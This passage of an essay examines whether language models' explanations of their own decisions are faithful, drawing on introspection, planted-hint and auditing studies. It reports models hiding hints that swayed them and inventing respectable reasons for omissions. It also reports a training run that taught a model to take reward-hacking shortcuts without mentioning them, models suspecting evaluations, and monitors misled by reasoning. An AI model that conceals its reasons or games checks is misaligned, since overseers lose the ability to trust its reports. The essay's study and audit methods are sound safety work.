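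The comparison with people is incomplete, however, because Plunkett and colleagues had no observers like those in Morris and colleagues' study. An outsider who saw enough of a model's choices could calculate its weights, which is how the researchers measured them. Their experiment shows that the models' reports contained real information about their preferences, but it doesn't show that an observer couldn't have obtained the same information.

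### Explanations that help others predict

A more practical test is whether a model's explanation of one decision helps someone predict its decision in a similar case. If the explanation for a diagnosis of probable heart disease is the patient's age, a reader should expect a different answer for a similar but younger patient. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, using 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases on topics such as illness, staff leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas. Five models, including some of the 18, acted as readers and predicted the decision in the second case of each pair, once without the explanation of the first decision and once with it.

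Every model's explanations helped, eliminating between 11% and 37% of the errors that the readers made without them. If a reader gets 70 cases in 100 right unaided, eliminating a third of the errors raises the score to 80.

To test whether any sensible explanation might have helped, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5. The substitutes were nearly as useful as the originals.

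| Family of models | Errors eliminated by the model's own explanation | Errors eliminated by another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

In each model family, a model's own explanation helped readers slightly more than an outsider's, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. The model's own explanation removed about 34 of every 100 errors, and the outsider's removed about 31. Readers could therefore have got most of the benefit from any competent explainer.

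Some of the remaining advantage may also come from the reasoning that many of these models write out before they answer, which a model could consult when explaining itself. The Gemma models do not write out reasoning first, and they had the smallest advantage. Mayne and colleagues' outsiders had also seen the model give only one answer, whereas those in Binder and colleagues' experiment had studied thousands. The former resemble the people who guessed how a spilled cup of coffee would affect their view of a job applicant, and better-informed outsiders might have done as well as the model itself.

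About 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five readers. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that when the numbers are equal it is better not to intervene. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, though a reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

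### Concepts placed inside a model

Researchers can change a language model's internal state directly and then ask whether it noticed, which nobody can do with a chicken sexer. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of models made by Anthropic, his employer, as they responded to "Tell me about dust" and similar requests. He subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that stood for dust. He then added this pattern to a model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought was about.

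Nothing in the conversation mentioned dust, so an outsider who read only the conversation could not have known the answer. Lindsey also required the model to say that it had noticed something before it named the concept. Otherwise it might have said "dust" first and then inferred from its own words that there was something to notice.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, met these conditions in about 20% of trials at the strength and layer that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. This suggests a false alarm rate below about 3%, so a correct report has a likelihood ratio of at least 6 or 7. A denial is very weak evidence that nothing was injected, because the model missed most injections. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", it denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

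Lindsey checked that the injections did not just make the model more likely to answer yes to any question, and they had no such effect on unrelated questions that it normally answered with a no. He also asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections. It answered yes more often when he had injected something, but only two answers in 50 suggested that it had noticed the concept. Even when it named the right concept, it often described the thought as intrusive or intense, and nobody has a way to check those details.

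Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles Johansson and colleagues', in which people defended choices they had not made. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model said the word was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for bread to its activations before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal state. The model was better at spotting the swap than Johansson and colleagues' participants, but Lindsey could deceive it by altering its activations.

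### Rerunning, remembering and noticing that something is odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that none of these results establishes introspection in a strong sense, which would require a model to represent its own states as its own. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside it passed a threshold. Its reports might be perfectly reliable, but few people would say it was examining itself. Singh and colleagues describe several less impressive ways a model could arrive at a true self-report.

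Binder and colleagues suggested that a model could predict its own answer by running the task internally and reporting on the result. A model asked for the second letter of the word it would give for a mountain might internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed when asked about stories and reviews they would write, which are too long to compose internally before answering. Similarly, a chicken sexer asked what she would call a certain chick could look at it and see what she was inclined to say. She would know her verdict better than an outsider would, but this would not tell her which cue she had used.

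A model could also describe its reasons by recalling a stored fact. When Plunkett and colleagues trained a model to choose flats as Macbeth would, they may also have taught it that Macbeth likes high ceilings. It could then repeat this without consulting whatever was producing its choices, much as a stockbroker might repeat what he was taught about weighing a company's figures. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this is possible. The model's report would still be useful, but it could go out of date if the model's choices changed and the stored fact did not.

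A self-report can also depend entirely on the input. In an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model learned to predict labels that the researchers had calculated from its own activations, which looked like privileged access. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict such labels just as well from the words alone. When they used labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

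Another objection to Lindsey's experiment is that a model that reports an injected thought may have detected only that something is odd. To test this, researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. They could not test the Claude models, so they used openly available ones. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they also frequently reported an injection when only the prompt was odd. Both models still failed to distinguish injections from odd prompts when they were given the option of naming the prompt as the cause.

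This weakens the claim that models detect tampering specifically. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they have some access to their own states, because an instruction to be obsessed with apples presumably changes a model's activations too. A person who feels feverish may be right about the fever and wrong about whether a virus or a vaccine caused it. Singh and colleagues themselves say that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. Claude Opus 4.1 also had to name the concept, which it could not have done from a vague sense that something was odd. Other models seem worse at this. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that the models they studied could detect an injection but could not reliably identify the concept, and often named common words instead.

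Training can improve both abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa, who trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy. The models named 71.2% of concepts they had not trained on and raised no false alarms. Singh and colleagues would reply that such training may install a special-purpose detector and reveal nothing about what models can do without that training.

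### Do the report and the decision have a common source?

These disputes are hard to settle by counting correct reports, since a model could produce the same words by recalling a stored fact or by observing its own processing. But researchers can examine which parts of a model produce its decisions and which produce its reports. This lets them look directly for a shared cause, whereas Biederman and Shiffrar had to infer from shared mistakes that novices and professionals were using the same cue.

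Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with invented characters on Qwen3-32B, a model whose inner workings can be inspected, and saved copies of it during training. An early copy already chose much as the characters should (its weights had a correlation of .82 with the intended ones), but it reported those weights poorly (.25). A later copy chose only slightly better (.92) and reported its weights far better (.83), although it had never been trained to report weights.

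The difference seems to depend on where the model stores the preferences. Text passes through the model's layers in order, and the later copy stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this made them available to the parts of the model that put information into words. To test this, they took a smaller model that had failed to report its preferences and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. This forced the model to store the preferences early, and its reports became markedly better.

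They then built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means the two tasks relied on the parts in the same proportions, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. So the researchers could tell the groups apart without reading any reports. All the models came from the same two starting points, though, and nobody knows yet whether the measure would work on a model with a different history.

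Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, provide the best evidence against the idea that models describe themselves by recalling stored facts. They trained models to say whether an answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a user's suggested answer, were missing. The correct responses in the training data described the original model's behaviour, which drifted slightly during training, so some of those responses became false. A model that had memorised facts about itself should have kept giving the outdated responses.

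Where the model's old and new behaviour differed, it described the new behaviour 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions, 82% on moral judgements of people's conduct and 63% on whether it would refuse a request. Its explanations matched its new behaviour better only when the researchers also trained it to stay close to its original behaviour. Without that constraint, its behaviour changed more, and its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own.

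Guo and colleagues also altered activations at many points in the model that described itself well. Changes that affected its answer tended to affect its explanation too. The correlation across those points was .89, compared with .53 in the model trained without the constraint. One would expect this if the model was rerunning the task, or at least using much of the same machinery for both. Guo and colleagues do not claim that it was aware of anything.

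### Identifying a state without explaining a decision

Another approach is to translate a model's activations into English without asking the model for its reasons. A natural language autoencoder, developed at Anthropic, does this with two adapted copies of the model. One turns a set of activations into a short description, and the other is trained to recreate the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the recreated activations are close to the originals. In the Claude models that Anthropic has studied, the recreated activations capture between 60% and 80% of the variation in the originals.

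Šekrst and Geld object that success here shows only that a description identifies a state, not that it explains what the state does. A chicken sexer could label a rare bead "type 17", and a colleague with the same album could use the label to find the right picture, but the label would not explain why the bead indicates a male.

The difference matters when the description sounds like a reason. For example, the tool might describe a state as the model's belief that someone is testing it. Anthropic's researchers showed that the measure of this state changes as expected for such a belief when they make a prompt more or less realistic. But Šekrst and Geld point out that it would change in the same way if the state only registered artificial wording.

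The descriptions can still be useful leads. Some suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. The researchers also edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and used the difference to alter the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This change in behaviour confirmed the description as an explanation, which is a separate test from recreating the activations.

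### Which self-reports carry extra information?

The evidence for an advantage varies with what the model is reporting and with whom it has to beat.

| What the model reports | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features of its own short answers, after training | Another model trained on the same facts | Advantage of 13 to 17 percentage points |
| Whether hints or a challenge would change its answer | Another model trained on the same facts | No advantage |
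| How its answer depends on part of a prompt, after training | Its own earlier behaviour | Usually describes its current behaviour |
| Preferences instilled by training | The original model's guesses | Large advantage, but no test against an observer of its choices |
| Reasons for a decision between two options | Explanations by models that gave the same answer | Advantage of 2 to 4 percentage points |
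| A concept injected into its activations | What the conversation reveals | Correct in about a fifth of trials for the best models |
| Grammar and likely next words | Nearly identical models | No advantage |
| Its temperature | Another model reading the same text | No advantage |

A model's clearest advantage over an outside observer is in predicting what it would do, and in most cases this advantage appeared only after training. There is less evidence on whether it knows better why it does something, and the measured advantage there is small. Many of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, which are much less capable than the best ones now. Greater capability may help, since the two most capable models Lindsey tested did best, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the leading companies' models.

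An observer who can run the model as often as she likes has less need of its self-reports. She can ask it a question and read the second letter of its answer, and she can measure how much high ceilings affect its choices by testing it on a few dozen flats. Its reports could be most informative about decisions she cannot repeat or vary, but she is also least likely to catch a false report about those decisions.

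## How much weight should a self-report get when only part of it can be checked?

A system that can identify what influenced its answer may still leave it out of its explanation, and then its privileged access doesn't help the listener. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two small language models to predict whether adding a word or phrase to a question would change their answers. The correlation between the models' predictions and what happened rose from near zero to over .66. But when asked to explain their answers, the models still often left out the words they had correctly identified as influential.

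### Planted hints

Researchers usually test a model's candour by planting a hint. They ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with an added line such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested whether models acknowledge the hints they use to answer questions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the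 hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and was not consistently higher for larger ones.

The higher figures don't show that models became more candid between 2025 and 2026. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his scoring was more generous. A different scoring method raised his overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. The figure for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, probably because this method counted any mention of the professor, while the stricter method counted only reasoning that relied on him.

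Candour also depended on the hint. These are Young's figures by the stricter method:

| What the hint told the model | Share of cases in which the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
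| Someone had obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Most users read only the final answer. A rough keyword count found signs that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. That may be too strong, because the models were asked to select an answer, not to explain where it came from.

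Asking a model why it did something doesn't always reveal the reason. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into three models' reasoning, which the models continued as if they had written them. One inserted sentence told the model to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists because it hated humans. A milder version said to leave him off because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The models almost always listed Einstein without the insertions, but usually left him out with them. Across 50 such lists, the researchers asked why the item was missing. The three models gave the hateful reason in 1%, 5% and 18% of their replies, and the milder reason in 14%, 35% and 71%. Otherwise they tended to invent a respectable reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

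These percentages are probably a little low, because Hao and colleagues apparently asked the question even when the model had kept the item on its list. But DeepSeek-R1 kept the item more often with the milder reasons than with the hateful ones, so correcting for this would widen the difference.

Zaman and Srivastava (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025) object that an explanation can leave out a hint without being false, since every explanation leaves something out. They had small models explain the same answer many times. When given the professor hint, one model mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts in about 90% of cases, while two others stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hints were in hidden data or in marks beside the answers.

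This is a good reason not to call a model dishonest whenever its explanation leaves something out. But someone who wants to know whether the professor affected the answer learns no more from an incomplete explanation than from a false one, and few people will ask for 16 explanations of the same answer.

### Ratings that follow the wording

Self-reports can also change when nothing relevant has happened. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models a task without telling them it was impossible. They had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the models rated their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

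Some runs included a tool that Szeider described to the models as a way to clear built-up strain and reset their "internal processing state". The tool did not affect the task, and none of the 200 runs in the study succeeded. Yet the models' ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points right after they used it. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average fall was 1.48 points with the reset tool and zero with the neutral one. Most of the effect came from the tool's description, not from the message it returned. In two of the four models, the effect persisted despite an explicit instruction to ignore such language and report only on progress.

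Some of the fall might have happened anyway, if models used the reset tool when their ratings were unusually high. But over whole sessions, ratings rose more slowly in runs with the reset tool than in runs with the neutral one, which is harder to explain this way.

Szeider doesn't assume that the models feel anything. He also accepts that the description may have changed something inside them and that the ratings may have reported this change correctly. But the state of the task stayed the same, so the ratings would still mislead an engineer who used them to find out which of her AI agents was stuck.

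### Training on the written reasoning

Training can also make a model less open about taking shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a good score without doing the task properly. Google found this when it analysed a small training run that acted directly on the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results for one training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Training on the reasoning therefore probably made the model mention shortcuts less often, although this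 was one small run and not part of any released model.

According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's stated policy is to avoid training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning. Punishing a model for every shortcut the monitors find in its reasoning risks teaching it to stop writing about shortcuts.

### Auditing a self-report

An observer who can rerun a system can measure how far to believe its self-reports. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its AI system's loan decisions depend on the applicant's postcode.

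1. The bank takes a random sample of real applications. It records each decision and asks the system whether the postcode mattered.
2. It runs each application again with a different postcode and everything else the same. It also reruns some applications unchanged, to find out how often the decision changes by chance.
3. It compares the decisions that changed with what the system said about them.

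Cheah and colleagues used the same method on short stories. In one example, a man stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model's answer is that he wants to be helpful. If adding "secretly" changes the answer to wanting the credit, the model's explanation should mention the secrecy, but it should leave it out if the word changes nothing.

In a variation, the system names a change that would reverse its verdict, and the researchers make that change to see whether it does. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests ten models this way and also measures the size of each proposed change. Size matters because rewriting an entire loan application would reverse almost any decision without revealing what the original decision depended on.

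Suppose the bank audits 1,000 applications and finds that changing the postcode changes the decision in 200 of them. Suppose also that the system's self-report is "the postcode didn't matter" in 95% of the cases where that is true and in 60% of the cases where it is false.

| | Postcode mattered | Postcode did not matter |
|---|---|---|
| System said it mattered | 80 | 40 |
| System said it did not | 120 | 760 |

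The system denies that the postcode mattered in 95% of cases where it didn't and 60% of cases where it did. A denial is therefore about 1.6 times as likely when the postcode didn't matter, and an admission is 8 times as likely when it did. Before asking, the bank should put the chance that the postcode affected a given decision at 20%. A denial lowers this to about 14%, while an admission raises it to 67%. Admissions are much more informative because the system rarely makes a false one but often denies a real influence.

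The system was right about the postcode in 840 of the 1,000 cases. This 84% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that denied everything would have scored 80% while giving the bank no information.

An admission also doesn't prove that the postcode mattered. If postcodes affected only 2% of decisions, an admission from the same system would raise the probability to 14%. The bank would still have good reason to look at that decision first.

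The value of an admission depends heavily on how often the system makes false ones. If it wrongly blamed the postcode in 10% of cases instead of 5%, the ratio for an admission would fall from 8 to 4. Planted-hint tests usually can't measure the rate of false admissions because researchers count only the cases where the hint worked, so a model that blamed every word in every question would get a perfect score. Young's overall rate of about 70% would give an admission a ratio of 14 if models also named 5% of the hints that had no effect, but only 2 if they named 35% of them.

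The same arithmetic shows that, over the run, the failure of Google's model to mention a shortcut became weaker evidence that it hadn't taken one. If the model never mentioned a shortcut it hadn't taken, then at the start of the run it was about nine times as likely to stay silent when it had taken no shortcut as when it had taken one. By the end, it was less than three times as likely.

An audit can miss influences too. If an applicant's low income and postcode were each enough for a refusal, changing the postcode alone would not change the decision, and an honest admission that the postcode counted would look false. The bank can reduce this problem by changing both together, or by recording the system's score for each applicant as well as its decision. It should also word its question about the postcode in several ways. If the answers change with the wording while the decisions stay the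 same, as the strain ratings did in Szeider's experiment, the bank should give the answers less weight.

Auditing people this way is harder because a loan officer who sees the same application twice will probably remember it. Psychologists therefore often have to settle for results about groups.

### From checked cases to unchecked ones

The bank needs the system's reports most when it can't run the test, for instance because it has replaced the system that made the decision, or because nobody can change the tone of an applicant's letter without changing other things. To use its ratios in these cases, the bank has to assume that the system is about as candid in them as in the cases the bank could check.

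A model's candour in the part of a self-report that can be checked is often weak evidence of its candour in the rest. In Young's experiment, a model's candour about a grader's expectations did little to predict its candour about its own supposed earlier answer. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. When Cheah and colleagues trained two models to be candid about randomly inserted words, one became slightly more candid about opinions the user had expressed, and the other didn't.

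The bank should therefore audit each kind of factor separately. It has particular reason to worry about factors nobody thought to test, because it relies on the system's reports to find them. Suppose the system reports using such a factor only 10% of the time when it did, and 5% of the time when it didn't. A report that it used the factor is then twice as likely if it did as if it didn't. A report that it didn't use the factor is only 1.06 times as likely if that is true as if it is false, so it is almost no evidence.

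A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Exame reports that OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real user sessions studied from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. These figures count suspicions that the models wrote down, so they don't show that any model changed its behaviour as a result.

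Even a modest change could distort an audit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when the postcode has influenced a decision, the bank's system admits it 52% of the time if it suspects a test and 12% of the time if it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 70% of audited cases, the bank will measure an admission rate of 40%. If it suspects one in 15% of ordinary cases, the admission rate in ordinary use is 18%. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 3.6 instead of the 8 calculated from the audit, and a denial has a ratio of less than 1.2.

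The best precaution is to audit real cases that the system cannot distinguish from others, much as a fingerprint laboratory could mix samples with known answers into its ordinary work. The bank should also choose which cases to check only after the system has given its reports.

It may help that models have had trouble disguising their reasoning on purpose. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which models had to follow instructions about their written reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most models stayed below 10%. The same models succeeded between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time when the instructions were about their final answers. Reasoning therefore seems harder to fake than an explanation written for the user. However, Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1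 Pro, released before this test existed, had more control over its reasoning than any current model. A model can also leave something out without planning to hide it, as the one in Google's small training run may have done.

The bank should also ask whether training would have encouraged the report even if it were false. Developers train models to seem helpful and well-behaved, so we would expect a model to deny discriminating by postcode whether or not it does. An admission that makes the model look bad is usually more convincing. Hao and colleagues' models concealed hateful reasons much more often than mild ones, so an audit of harmless reasons would overestimate how often the models disclose hateful ones.

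That rule can reverse if a developer rewards confessions, because the model may then confess to influences that did not exist. Cheah and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding their models for mentioning a factor when it had changed the answer and for leaving it out when it had not. They also checked whether the models were cheating, for example by copying out the question to mention everything in it. A developer who trains on some factors should still keep others back for the audit, since a high score on the trained factors may not carry over to the rest.

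### Ignoring, trusting or auditing

A persuasive explanation can make an observer's judgement worse, so it might seem safer to ignore self-reports altogether. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, looked for violations in records of another's actions. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the other model's full reasoning.

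That is a serious warning, though OpenAI hasn't said how many records the comparison involved or why the monitor did worse. Exame adds that models from the same family may share blind spots, and that in other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would have missed. Anyone who ignored all self-reports would also lose the admissions, which in the bank's example are much stronger evidence than the denials. Nobody has time to test every factor that might have influenced a decision, and an admission can suggest which one to test first. A monitor could judge the actions first, then read the reasoning only for reasons to be more suspicious.

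Other people might prefer to believe an AI system unless they have some reason not to, as they do with each other. In 1764 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that children could learn very little otherwise. In 1993 Tyler Burge defended the related view that a person may accept what someone tells her unless she has stronger reasons to doubt it. David Hume thought instead that people trust testimony because they have found that it usually matches the facts. But people have personally checked only a tiny part of what they have learned from others, so Hume's view makes ordinary trust hard to justify.

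If people deserve trust when they report their reasons, it may seem unfair to insist on checking a machine's reports. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study were not reliable about their reasons either, since they said they had chosen between identical stockings on quality. Language models also learned to explain themselves from human writing, most of which was presumably sincere.

A sincere person's explanation is useful because it is connected in some way to what went on in her mind, but a model can learn to give similar explanations without that connection. Reid's argument also relied on a natural tendency to tell the truth, and a developer can weaken any such tendency in a model by penalising the wrong thing. Hospitals may have the same problem, since nurses who expect to be punished for admitting mistakes have a reason to keep quiet about them.

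Contrary evidence also overrides default trust. The planted-hint tests provide such evidence by showing that many models often leave out or misstate what influenced them. Someone who agrees with Burge that people should generally believe each other can therefore still doubt a model's denial that a professor's opinion swayed it. Likewise, the shoppers' mistakes are a reason to trust people less about why they chose something, but not to trust machines more.

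Weighting reports by audit treats people and machines alike. It lets a candid system earn more trust than an evasive one, and the same system can earn more trust on one subject than on another. The main objection is that an audit can give false precision, because the bank wants to apply the ratio of 8 to cases it can't check, but that figure came from cases it could. An audit can also go out of date when the developer retrains the system.

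To allow for both problems, the bank can use lower ratios for unchecked cases than the audit suggests and repeat the audit after every update. When it has no relevant audit, it should give a denial no weight, so it should not tell an applicant that her postcode made no difference just because the system denied using it. It should still look into an admission if that takes little effort.
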